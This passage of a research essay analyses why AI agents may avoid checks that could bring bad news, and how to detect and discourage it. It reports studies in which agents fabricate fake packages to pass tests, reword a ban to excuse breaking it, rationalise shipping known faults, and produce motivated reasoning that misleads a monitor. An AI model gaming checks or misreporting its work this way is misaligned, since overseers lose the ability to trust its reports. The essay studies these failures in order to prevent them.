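| Inattention | No change | Perhaps more checks | More checks | No change |
| Habit | No change | Little change | Little change | No change |
| Avoidance | Little change | More or fewer checks | Little change | More checks |

Higher stakes can increase or decrease avoidance. They give the agent a reason to look if a fault harms it whether or not it looks, but a reason not to look if it is penalized only for faults it knew about. The last column distinguishes avoidance from everything else only if the check stays equally useful when a good result becomes more likely.

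Engländer and colleagues found that a neutral reminder made agents more likely to use the planted solution, which points to inattention. But their categories for the agents' reasoning did not include expecting an unwelcome result, so a study of avoidance would have to add that category.

### The same check on another agent's work

Suppose an agent has to deliver a program that shows signs of a fault. In one arm of an experiment the agent wrote the program itself, and in the other it takes over an identical program from another agent. In both arms, the agent can run the same two-minute test, it has to make any repairs, and a faulty delivery does the same damage. Researchers count how often it runs the test. If it tests the other agent's program in 70% of trials and its own in 60%, the effort of testing and repair can't explain the gap, and neither can the damage from a faulty delivery.

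Detecting a gap of that size takes many runs. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, each arm needs about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.7\times0.3+0.6\times0.4)}{(0.7-0.6)^2} \approx 353.$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of reporting a gap when none exists, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Detecting a gap between 70% and 40% would take only about 40 runs per arm. The formula assumes independent runs. If researchers run each task ten times and the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.3, they need 3.7 times as many runs, or about 1,300 per arm for the earlier, smaller gap, although using the same tasks in both arms offsets much of that increase.

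Several experiments come close to this design, but they measure how models judge work instead of whether models test it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate code patches the models had written. The researchers scored the ratings by AUC, here the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen correct patch above a randomly chosen faulty one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC was 0.99 when the patch appeared as user text in a new conversation, 0.92 when it was the model's previous turn, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated it in a single response. Ratings of faulty patches rose the most.

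Telling a model who had written a patch made little difference to its score, typically less than half a point out of ten. To test how a model judges its own work, researchers should therefore use work it actually produced in the same conversation. Labels can still matter in other settings. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that all ten models tested gave higher scores to work labelled as their own than to work labelled as another's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised their scores for "own" work, whereas GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for others' work. Without a third condition that names no author, researchers could mistake harshness towards others for leniency towards oneself.

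A gap between how well a model corrects its own work and how well it corrects others' also need not come from a wish to avoid bad news. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) places the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer. Across 14 open models without training in extended reasoning, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in the model's own answer, so a model that corrected 80% of the user's errors would correct about 28% of its own. But adding the single word "Wait" after the error removed 89.3% of this shortfall. The word gives no information about whether the answer is right, so it shouldn't make the result of checking any more welcome.

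Tsui traces the gap to training data. The median number of correction words, such as "wait" or "however", was zero in ordinary collections of example answers and 30 to 170 in two collections written by reasoning models. Models trained on few examples of writers correcting themselves may not have learned to do it.

Comparing how often an agent tests its own programs with how often it tests programs written by others can also miss avoidance. An agent that wants to finish quickly has the same reason to avoid a failed test whoever wrote the program, so it may skip the test equally often in both cases. To detect this, researchers have to vary the result the agent expects while keeping the value of the test fixed.

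For example, suppose an agent earns 10 for delivering a correct program, loses 10 for delivering a faulty one, and earns 0 for delivering nothing. If the chance of a fault is 30%, the agent's best choice without a test is to deliver, which earns 4 on average, and a perfect test would raise this to 7. If the chance is 70%, its best choice without a test is to deliver nothing, and a perfect test would raise its average earnings from 0 to 3. The test adds 3 to average earnings in both cases, so an agent that runs it at 30% but skips it and delivers anyway at 70% behaves as avoidance predicts. Combining this with the own-work comparison gives four groups, and testing whether authorship changes the effect of the expected result by 10 percentage points takes about 700 runs per group.

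### Comparing choices with the value of a check

Researchers can also look for avoidance across many decisions whose payoffs they know. One way is to fit a model of the form

$$\log\frac{P(\text{check})}{1-P(\text{check})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 V - \beta_2 c + \beta_3 w.$$

$V$ is the value of the check before costs, $c$ is its cost, and $w$ is the probability of a welcome result. An agent that weighs only value and cost has a $\beta_3$ of zero, while a positive $\beta_3$ suggests avoidance. If an agent checks 60% of the time when $w$ is 0.3 and 70% of the time when $w$ is 0.7, with $V$ and $c$ unchanged, its $\beta_3$ is about 1.1.

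For language models this is still a proposal, and SAFE shows why it needs purpose-built scenarios. In that benchmark, raising the probability of an issue makes inspection both more valuable and more likely to bring bad news. Tafveez found that models responded weakly to probability, but the benchmark can't show whether they neglected it or whether a reluctance to hear bad news partly offset the greater value of inspecting.

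The method also assumes that the agent's estimates of value guide its actions. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) tested this assumption with tools that had stopped returning useful results. Every model whose judgements the researchers recorded called the results useless 97–100% of the time, yet the models kept searching. In agents with 7 to 8 billion parameters, each additional judgement of "useless" made the agent one or two percentage points *less* likely to stop and answer. After five such judgements in a row, these agents answered on at most 0.4% of questions. If habit explains this excess searching, it could also make an agent skip a check it considers valuable.

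### Reading the log

An agent that prefers good news might stop checking as soon as it gets some, so its log would often end just after a passing test. A conscientious programmer's log would often end there too, because a failing test means there is still work to do and a passing one may mean the work is finished.

An agent's choice of which tests to rerun can reveal avoidance. Suppose a test is unreliable, so that a correct program passes 80% of the time and a faulty one 20%. An agent accepts the first pass but reruns a failed test up to twice without changing the program. A faulty program then has a 49% chance of passing at least once. If one program in five is faulty, a program that eventually passes has an 11% chance of being faulty, compared with 6% for one that passes a single test. An agent that reruns only failures may honestly believe that tests fail by accident. But if accidental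 passes are equally likely, it should also rerun some passes, and the log shows whether it does.

Researchers can go further by repeating the agent's decision with different data. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) does this for agents that analyse datasets, by resetting the agent and replaying it on resampled versions of the data. If the agent is more likely to choose its original analysis again when a sample happens to favour that analysis, the results influenced the choice. The method then corrects the reported p-value, a measure of how surprising a result would be if there were no effect. It works only if researchers can reset the agent and run its analysis code. It detects selection based on results, whatever the motive, so it finds nothing if the agent never looks at any result.

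The log also has to record how an agent interprets its results. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers told two agents to choose the defensible analysis whose result was closest to a hypothesis. Across 20 runs per group, the share of estimates that were significantly negative rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, with overlapping confidence intervals in both cases. For the first agent, the instruction changed the verdict rather than the estimates, so a log of the calculations alone would have shown little of its effect. In one run, for instance, the agent loosened its significance threshold to accept a p-value of 0.10.

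Avoidance might also show up as gaps that are too neat, such as tests of every function except the one that just caused trouble. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, give an analogy from writing. They told models to write a story while avoiding anything associated with a secret word. When the word was "patience", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about a man who smashes a plate and speeds off in his car.

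When a reader model had to pick which of two such stories had a given secret word, it was right only 25% of the time for Opus, well below the 50% expected by chance. Avoiding the subject had left a trace, since reversing the reader's answers would make them right 75% of the time. Telling the reader to look for conspicuous absences raised its accuracy to 59.5% for Opus but only to 38.8% for Llama 4, so gaps are hard to interpret without a comparison. The models had also been told to avoid something, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could find a skipped test this way.

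### Reasons that don't match the effects

Researchers have studied avoidance in language models most directly by comparing an agent's stated reasons with the effects of changing its situation. SAFE did this by editing scenarios and found mismatches in both directions. The method needs scenarios that researchers can edit one feature at a time and a reliable way to classify explanations.

Classifying a model's explanations is the weaker part of detecting avoidance. In Tafveez, two people labeled 90 explanations of the decision to inspect or skip, and they agreed with the classifying model 92–94% of the time. But nearly every explanation fell into one category, weighing expected costs and benefits, so they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. A second set of labels covered decisions made after an inspection, and 98–99% of the explanations for going ahead despite a finding were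 labeled "rationalization". These included both o3's argument for accepting a real but minor fault to secure the launch bonus and its accurate remark that a documentation error affected nobody. A classifier for avoidance could similarly mistake a sound reason for skipping a check for an excuse.

Training can make excuses more common. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, used reinforcement learning to teach Llama 3 8B, a small language model, a tendency such as recommending immediate rewards over larger delayed ones. They then gave it written principles that required the opposite. Over ten rounds of training, the model followed the principles less often and increasingly misread them or played them down to justify what it had learned to do. In one case, it was supposed to favour long-term benefit but chose the immediate reward, arguing that "I may not even need it in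 a year".

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of the researchers also scored 50 examples. The two scores matched exactly on 27 and were within one point on 46. With scores grouped as low or high, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.80.

A small monitoring model, the original Llama 3 8B, did worse. It correctly flagged some violations when it saw only the principles and the final answer, but approved the same answers after reading the reasoning. The number of such cases grew with training. The reasoning misled Gemini in at most 2 of about 60 cases.

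Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning. A written argument is unfaithful if it doesn't match how the model reached its answer. Motivated reasoning can be an accurate record of a process that was a search for excuses from the start, so a more accurate transcript wouldn't solve the problem.

The evidence is limited. The researchers trained one small model, ran each experiment once and reported no error bars. In every main experiment except the one on harmful requests, the prompt asked the model for its preferred answer before it considered the principles, which encourages it to justify that answer afterward. The model also had all the relevant information in front of it. It is still unknown whether training on work that looks finished teaches agents to rationalize skipping a test.

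### Probing for an expected failure

A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts something from a network's internal activations. Researchers could use one to estimate whether an agent represents its work as wrong just before it skips a check, without relying on the agent's stated reasons. They need access to the activations, so they can do this with open models, but they need the developer's cooperation for a commercial model.

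Probes can detect some of the information relevant to avoidance. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) trained probes on 22,714 runs of agents fixing real software. The probes predicted whether the current code passed the benchmark's tests with an AUC of up to 0.83 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 0.73 for Laguna-XS.2, compared with 0.50 for probes trained on randomly shuffled labels. They could also predict the outcome of later edits. For Laguna, the AUC 25 steps ahead was about 0.55 on one benchmark and 0.65 on the other.

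A probe may be detecting something simpler than a belief that the work is wrong. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) used a small model's activations to predict whether it would solve a programming task, before the model wrote any code, with an AUC of 0.881. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, presumably because longer tasks are usually harder. After Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from the activations, the AUC was still 0.842. But because the model had not yet written any code, the remaining signal must reflect the task or the model's chances of solving it, and can't be knowledge of a particular mistake.

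Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, came closer to probing for motive. They gave three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at one of the answers. They counted a response as motivated if the model switched to the hinted answer, and analysed only cases where its written reasoning never mentioned the hint. Before the model had written any reasoning, probes distinguished motivated responses from the rest with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82. Probes applied after the reasoning outperformed GPT-5 nano, which read the whole text. "Motivated" is a loose label for some of these responses, since one kind of hint was an expert's opinion, and a model might reasonably defer to it.

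The same method could be applied to skipped checks, though none of these three studies did so. Researchers would run each task with signs of a good result and with signs of a bad one, keep the value of the check fixed, and train a probe to recognise the runs in which the agent skipped because of the bad signs. They could also use an existing probe for correctness and compare how often agents skip a test when the probe predicts a fault and when it doesn't. An agent acting on the value of information should skip less often when it expects a fault it could still fix. An agent skipping out of habit should skip equally often in both cases, and one avoiding bad news should skip more often when it expects a fault.

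Such a comparison would need many runs, because the probes are often wrong about individual programs. Suppose one program in five is faulty, and a probe flags 75% of the faulty programs and 25% of the correct ones, which is roughly what an AUC of 0.83 allows. The probe would flag 35 of every 100 programs, and only 15 of those would be faulty. Difficulty could also produce a false sign of avoidance, since an agent near the end of a long, hard task may be more likely to have made a mistake and have less time left to test. Researchers would therefore have to compare runs of similar length and difficulty.

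Even then, the result would be only a correlation. As Silva and colleagues point out, finding information in a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it. To show that the agent skips the test because it expects a failure, researchers would have to change the internal signal of expected failure directly and see whether the agent then runs the test.

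## How avoidance can be discouraged

An agent has a reason to avoid a check when a bad result would leave it worse off than not knowing. One remedy is to make not knowing worse. If a factory scrapped every untested part, for instance, an inspector could no longer gain by leaving the test rig switched off. Sometimes no rule is needed, because buyers already treat a seller's silence as bad news.

### Silence as bad news

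*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller whose boxes hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller can't lie, because buyers can count the apples after the sale, but he can say as little as he likes. If he says "at least six", buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, because if it held seven he could have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude that it is empty. His best choice is therefore to state the true number.

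Economists call this *unravelling*. Suppose products have quality scores from 1 to 5, all equally common, and buyers at first assume that a silent seller's product is average, a 3. Sellers with a 4 or 5 then announce their scores, which lowers the average among silent sellers to 2. Sellers with a 3 then gain by announcing theirs, followed by sellers with a 2, until only sellers with a 1 stay silent.

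Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who can withhold data but can't misreport them. The result requires that the buyer can detect when the salesman has withheld something. The buyer then does best to assume that the withheld data are very unfavourable.

That condition often fails because a silent seller may never have tested the product. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) points out that this possibility limits how much a firm loses by hiding a bad result. Suppose sellers run the factory's strict test on half of their parts and announce only the passes. A buyer who hears nothing about a part should put the chance of a fault at 30%, not far above the 20% for parts in general. If buyers knew that sellers tested every part, silence would mean a failed test and a 69% chance of a fault.

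Even the highest-quality sellers may withhold information. Bond and Zeng (2018) cite research in which the highest-rated restaurants didn't disclose their hygiene ratings, while restaurants with fairly high ratings disclosed theirs to stand out from worse ones.

### Duties to disclose

Requiring sellers to disclose their test results can discourage them from testing. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, show that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. When it is mandatory, an honest seller's silence means that the seller hasn't tested, so buyers have no reason to assume the seller is hiding a bad result.

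For example, suppose a buyer pays for a part in proportion to the chance that it is sound, from nothing if it is certainly faulty to 100 if it is certainly sound. The seller can run the strict test for free.

| Rule and buyers' assumption | Price after a pass | Price after a fail | Price if untested | Average price if tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to disclose | 97 | 31 | 80 | 80 |
| No duty, buyers assume all parts are tested | 97 | 31 | 31 | 80 |
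| No duty, buyers assume half are tested | 97 | 70 | 70 | 90 |

With the duty, testing can't raise the average price, because the possible posteriors average to the prior. Even a small cost would then deter the seller from testing. Without the duty, testing raises the average price from 31 to 80 or from 70 to 90.

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a duty to disclose reduces testing but doesn't necessarily end it, since a firm that learns its product's risk can set a better price. Society can be better off with or without the duty. The duty reveals bad results that firms would otherwise hide, but without it more firms test, and buyers hear more of the good results. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, cite an earlier result by Shavell that mandatory disclosure leads to the best outcome if both sides start out equally informed, and show that this no longer holds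 if the seller knows more before investigating. A coding agent that already suspects a fault in its program is in a similar position to that seller.

An instruction to "report every failed test" only requires disclosure, so an agent can satisfy it by running no tests. Asking the agent to list the tests it skipped closes this loophole.

### What the factory pays for

The factory can also change the inspector's pay. Under the rule that charged the inspector only for shipping parts known to have failed, running the strict test lost 2.6 per part. The table compares that rule with two others. Each faulty part that reaches a customer still does 60 worth of damage.

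| What the inspector earns | No test | Lenient test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per part shipped, minus 50 if it had failed a test | 10 | 9.24 | 7.40 |
| 10 per part that passes a test, nothing for untested parts | 0 | 9.24 | 7.40 |
| 10 per part shipped, minus 60 if it is faulty | 0 | 0.84 | 6.20 |

The second rule gets the inspector to test, but the inspector chooses the lenient test because the factory pays for passes and that test produces more of them. The inspector doesn't need to misread any result to get the extra passes. Customers then lose 8.40 per part on average, compared with 1.20 under the strict test.

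*Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) finds that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose how to test. It also shows that a planner could improve buyers' information and reduce wasteful testing by raising the standard for certification. In the factory, this would mean paying only for passes on the strict test. But a stricter test isn't always more informative to the market. According to *Certification Design with Common Values* (2022), a regulator who wants maximum transparency prefers a less precise test than a profit-seeking certifier would offer, because more sellers then get certified.

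The third rule makes the inspector pay for every faulty part shipped, whether or not anyone knew about the fault. The inspector can no longer benefit from not knowing, and so prefers the strict test for the same reason customers do. Polinsky and Shavell reach a similar conclusion about strict liability, under which firms pay for any harm their products cause, however careful they were. Customers then receive compensation regardless, so it makes no difference whether disclosure is mandatory.

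This remedy depends on tracing faults back to the inspector. If the factory traces only one faulty part in five, the expected charge falls from 60 to 12. The inspector then earns 1.7 on average by shipping even a part that has failed the strict test, so no test is worth running. The factory could restore the incentive by charging 300 for each fault it traces. But for an AI system in training, a rare, large penalty may be a noisy signal to learn from, and a fault that surfaces months later may come too late to affect the reward.

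### Paying for a better forecast

Another option is to pay for accurate beliefs. A *scoring rule* sets a payment based on a reported credence and what turns out to be true. A *proper* rule makes an honest report earn the most on average, but it may give the forecaster little reason to gather information first.

One common proper rule is quadratic. If the inspector reports a credence $r$ that a part is faulty, it could pay

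$$10\,\big(1-(r-x)^2\big),$$

where $x$ is 1 if the part is faulty and 0 if it is sound. An inspector who runs no test should report 0.2 and will earn 8.40 on average. The strict test raises this to 9.25, a gain of 0.85.

A simpler rule gives a stronger incentive to test without ever paying more than 10. The inspector calls each part "sound" or "faulty" and earns 2.50 for correctly calling it sound, 10 for correctly calling it faulty, and nothing for a wrong call. Without a test, either call earns 2 on average. The strict test raises that average by 1.60, to 3.60, while the lenient test raises it by only 0.56. If the inspector needs to gain at least 1 to make up for the effort of running the strict test, the simpler rule makes testing worthwhile and the quadratic rule doesn't.

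*Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2022) looks for rules that maximise this gain from effort, and shows that standard rules such as the quadratic one can produce a much smaller gain than the best rule.

The simpler rule works well because the two calls have the same expected payoff before the test, so evidence in either direction helps. This advantage mostly disappears if the designer misjudges the prior. For example, if one part in twenty is faulty, the strict test is worth only 0.21 under the same payments. The rule also gives the inspector no reason to distinguish a 1% chance of a fault from a 15% chance. Like every scoring rule, it requires someone to eventually find out the truth, even about parts the inspector wanted to scrap.

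### Cheaper, required and random checks

Designers can also change how checks take place. Making a check cheaper helps if cost was the obstacle, as it usually was in SAFE. It helps less if a finding could get the project canceled. That risk deterred o3 even from free reviews.

Requiring a check works only to the extent that the requirement covers what matters. Polinsky and Shavell note that American rules require manufacturers to test bicycle brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one, and don't require them to test the durability of the brake cables. Mattress makers have to test how well their products resist a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic.

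Software agents can also pass a required check without doing the work it is meant to verify. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) studied agents that install what a program needs to run its tests. Each program in the experiments needed a package that the agent had no legitimate way to obtain. The honest response was to report failure, but most agents wrote a fake package with the right name. Repo2Run, one of the two systems tested, accepts an installation once it can load the test files, without running the tests, so a fake package is enough to pass.

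Random checks make it harder to prepare only for the inspection, and scheduled observations have a similar effect in a one-way interface. Suppose the factory pays the inspector 10 for each part that passes a test of the inspector's choice, then retests one shipped part in ten with a perfect test and charges the inspector for any fault. The inspector will prefer the strict test if the charge is above about 153. At a charge of 200, the inspector earns 7.00 per part with the strict test and 6.44 with the lenient one. But if the inspector can predict which parts the factory will retest, they can use the strict test only on those.

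### Who does the checking

Asking an agent to think about problems beforehand seems to help more than asking it to check its finished work. In *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, Chen and Arifuzzaman gave models raw data files with hidden hazards, such as mismatched units or missing records. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5 follow a fixed procedure: plan the task, do the work, verify the answer and retry if verification failed. The share of relevant hazards it mentioned rose from 74% to 90%, and its average task score rose from 0.71 to 0.90.

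The planning stage accounted for 57% of the improvement in the score, more tolerant handling of badly formatted answers for 48%, and the verify-and-retry step for only 6%. Some tasks got worse, which offset about 10%. The procedure used 1.36 times as many tokens on average and didn't help two weaker models, one of which stopped early or wandered, while the other ran out of context.

Earlier work also found that self-checking could do harm. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) had a 2023 version of GPT-4 solve arithmetic puzzles, colour graphs and plan sequences of actions, then criticise and revise its own answers. Its performance fell on most of these tasks, partly because it often rejected correct solutions. Performance improved substantially when a separate, reliable program checked the answers instead. Simply asking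 the model again until that program accepted an answer kept most of the gain, so reliable checking mattered more than detailed criticism.

A separate checker is therefore useful mainly if it is reliable. SetupX, the other system in Matter's study, has a verifier that can inspect the installation but can't change it. Two more agents then review the result, one looking for problems and the other judging whether they are real. All three are language models, and SetupX still accepted most of the runs with fake packages. The checkers had no installation of their own to defend, so their failure doesn't look like avoidance. They may have treated passing tests as proof that the package was genuine.

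### An acceptable way to fail

Prohibitions reduced fabrication in Matter's experiments but did not eliminate it. In SetupX, all 16 runs without a rule produced a fake package. When the prompt explicitly forbade this and included an instruction to report failure instead, 15 of 24 runs still produced one. Of the other nine, five refused and four ran out of steps. Putting the same rule in the project's documentation had little effect, partly because many agents never opened the file. In that condition, 21 of 24 runs produced a fake package.

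Some agents mentioned the rule and then redescribed what they were doing. One wrote that creating the package was "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround". A rule that depends on the agent's own description of its conduct allows this.

Matter then built a simpler agent to test combinations of measures. The table gives the number of runs, out of 16, in which each model faked the package.

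| Measures | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 |
| Tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| Reporting tool and general policy against cheating | 16 | 5 |
| The same, with fake packages named in the policy | 2 | 0 |
| Ban on fake packages in the prompt, with an instruction to stop | 3 | 0 |
| The same, with a reporting tool that ends the run | 0 | 0 |

Neither model used the reporting tool when it was the only measure. When the prompt included the ban and there was no tool, Qwen faked the package in only three of 16 runs, but in the other 13 it worked until it ran out of steps. With both the ban and the tool, Qwen could end the run by reporting failure, and it did so in 15 of 16 runs. The agents completed every control task, in which installation was possible, without reporting a false problem.

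These are small samples from two impossible tasks, and the remedy needed changes to work in other agents. In SetupX, offering the report as one more text command still left 7 of 16 runs with a fake package. None did after Matter replaced all the agent's text commands, including the report, with native tool calls, the format the simpler agent used. Repo2Run also needed a new prompt that put less emphasis on passing tests, and the removal of a reminder, repeated after every step, to pass them. Matter changed the prompt and the reminder together, so the experiment can't separate their effects, but it does suggest that repeated pressure to pass can defeat an instruction to report failure.

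Training can make admissions easier too. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a method in which a model answers, then writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. Training rewards this "confession" only for honesty, and admitting a shortcut doesn't reduce the reward for the answer. In evaluations designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing 4.4% of the time on average.

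Confessions reveal misbehaviour but don't prevent it, and a model can confess only what it knows. An agent that ran no tests can honestly say that it saw no failures. Like a duty to disclose, a confession has to cover skipped checks as well as bad results. Developers also have to ensure that the agent isn't penalized later for confessing, or it will again have a reason to stay ignorant.

Byrnes suggests overcoming people's reluctance to look for their own mistakes by making the possibility of being wrong less unpleasant and by making finding out more attractive. He thinks people often learn such habits when mistakes have quick consequences. For example, few people fool themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because they get wet if they are wrong.

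The first remedy resembles letting an artificial agent report failure without a penalty, and the second resembles rewarding it for finding faults. Suppose the factory keeps the original rule that made testing unattractive, but also pays the inspector 20 for each failed part that turns out to be faulty. The inspector now earns 11 per part with the strict test, 10.44 with the lenient test, and 10 with no test.

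If the inspector also makes the parts, the bounty creates an incentive to make faulty ones. With the strict test, a faulty part earns its maker 19 on average and a sound one only 9. A coding agent rewarded for finding bugs in its own program would likewise gain by planting some. The factory can avoid this by paying the bounty to someone who doesn't make the parts, much as an organisation has a red team look for flaws.
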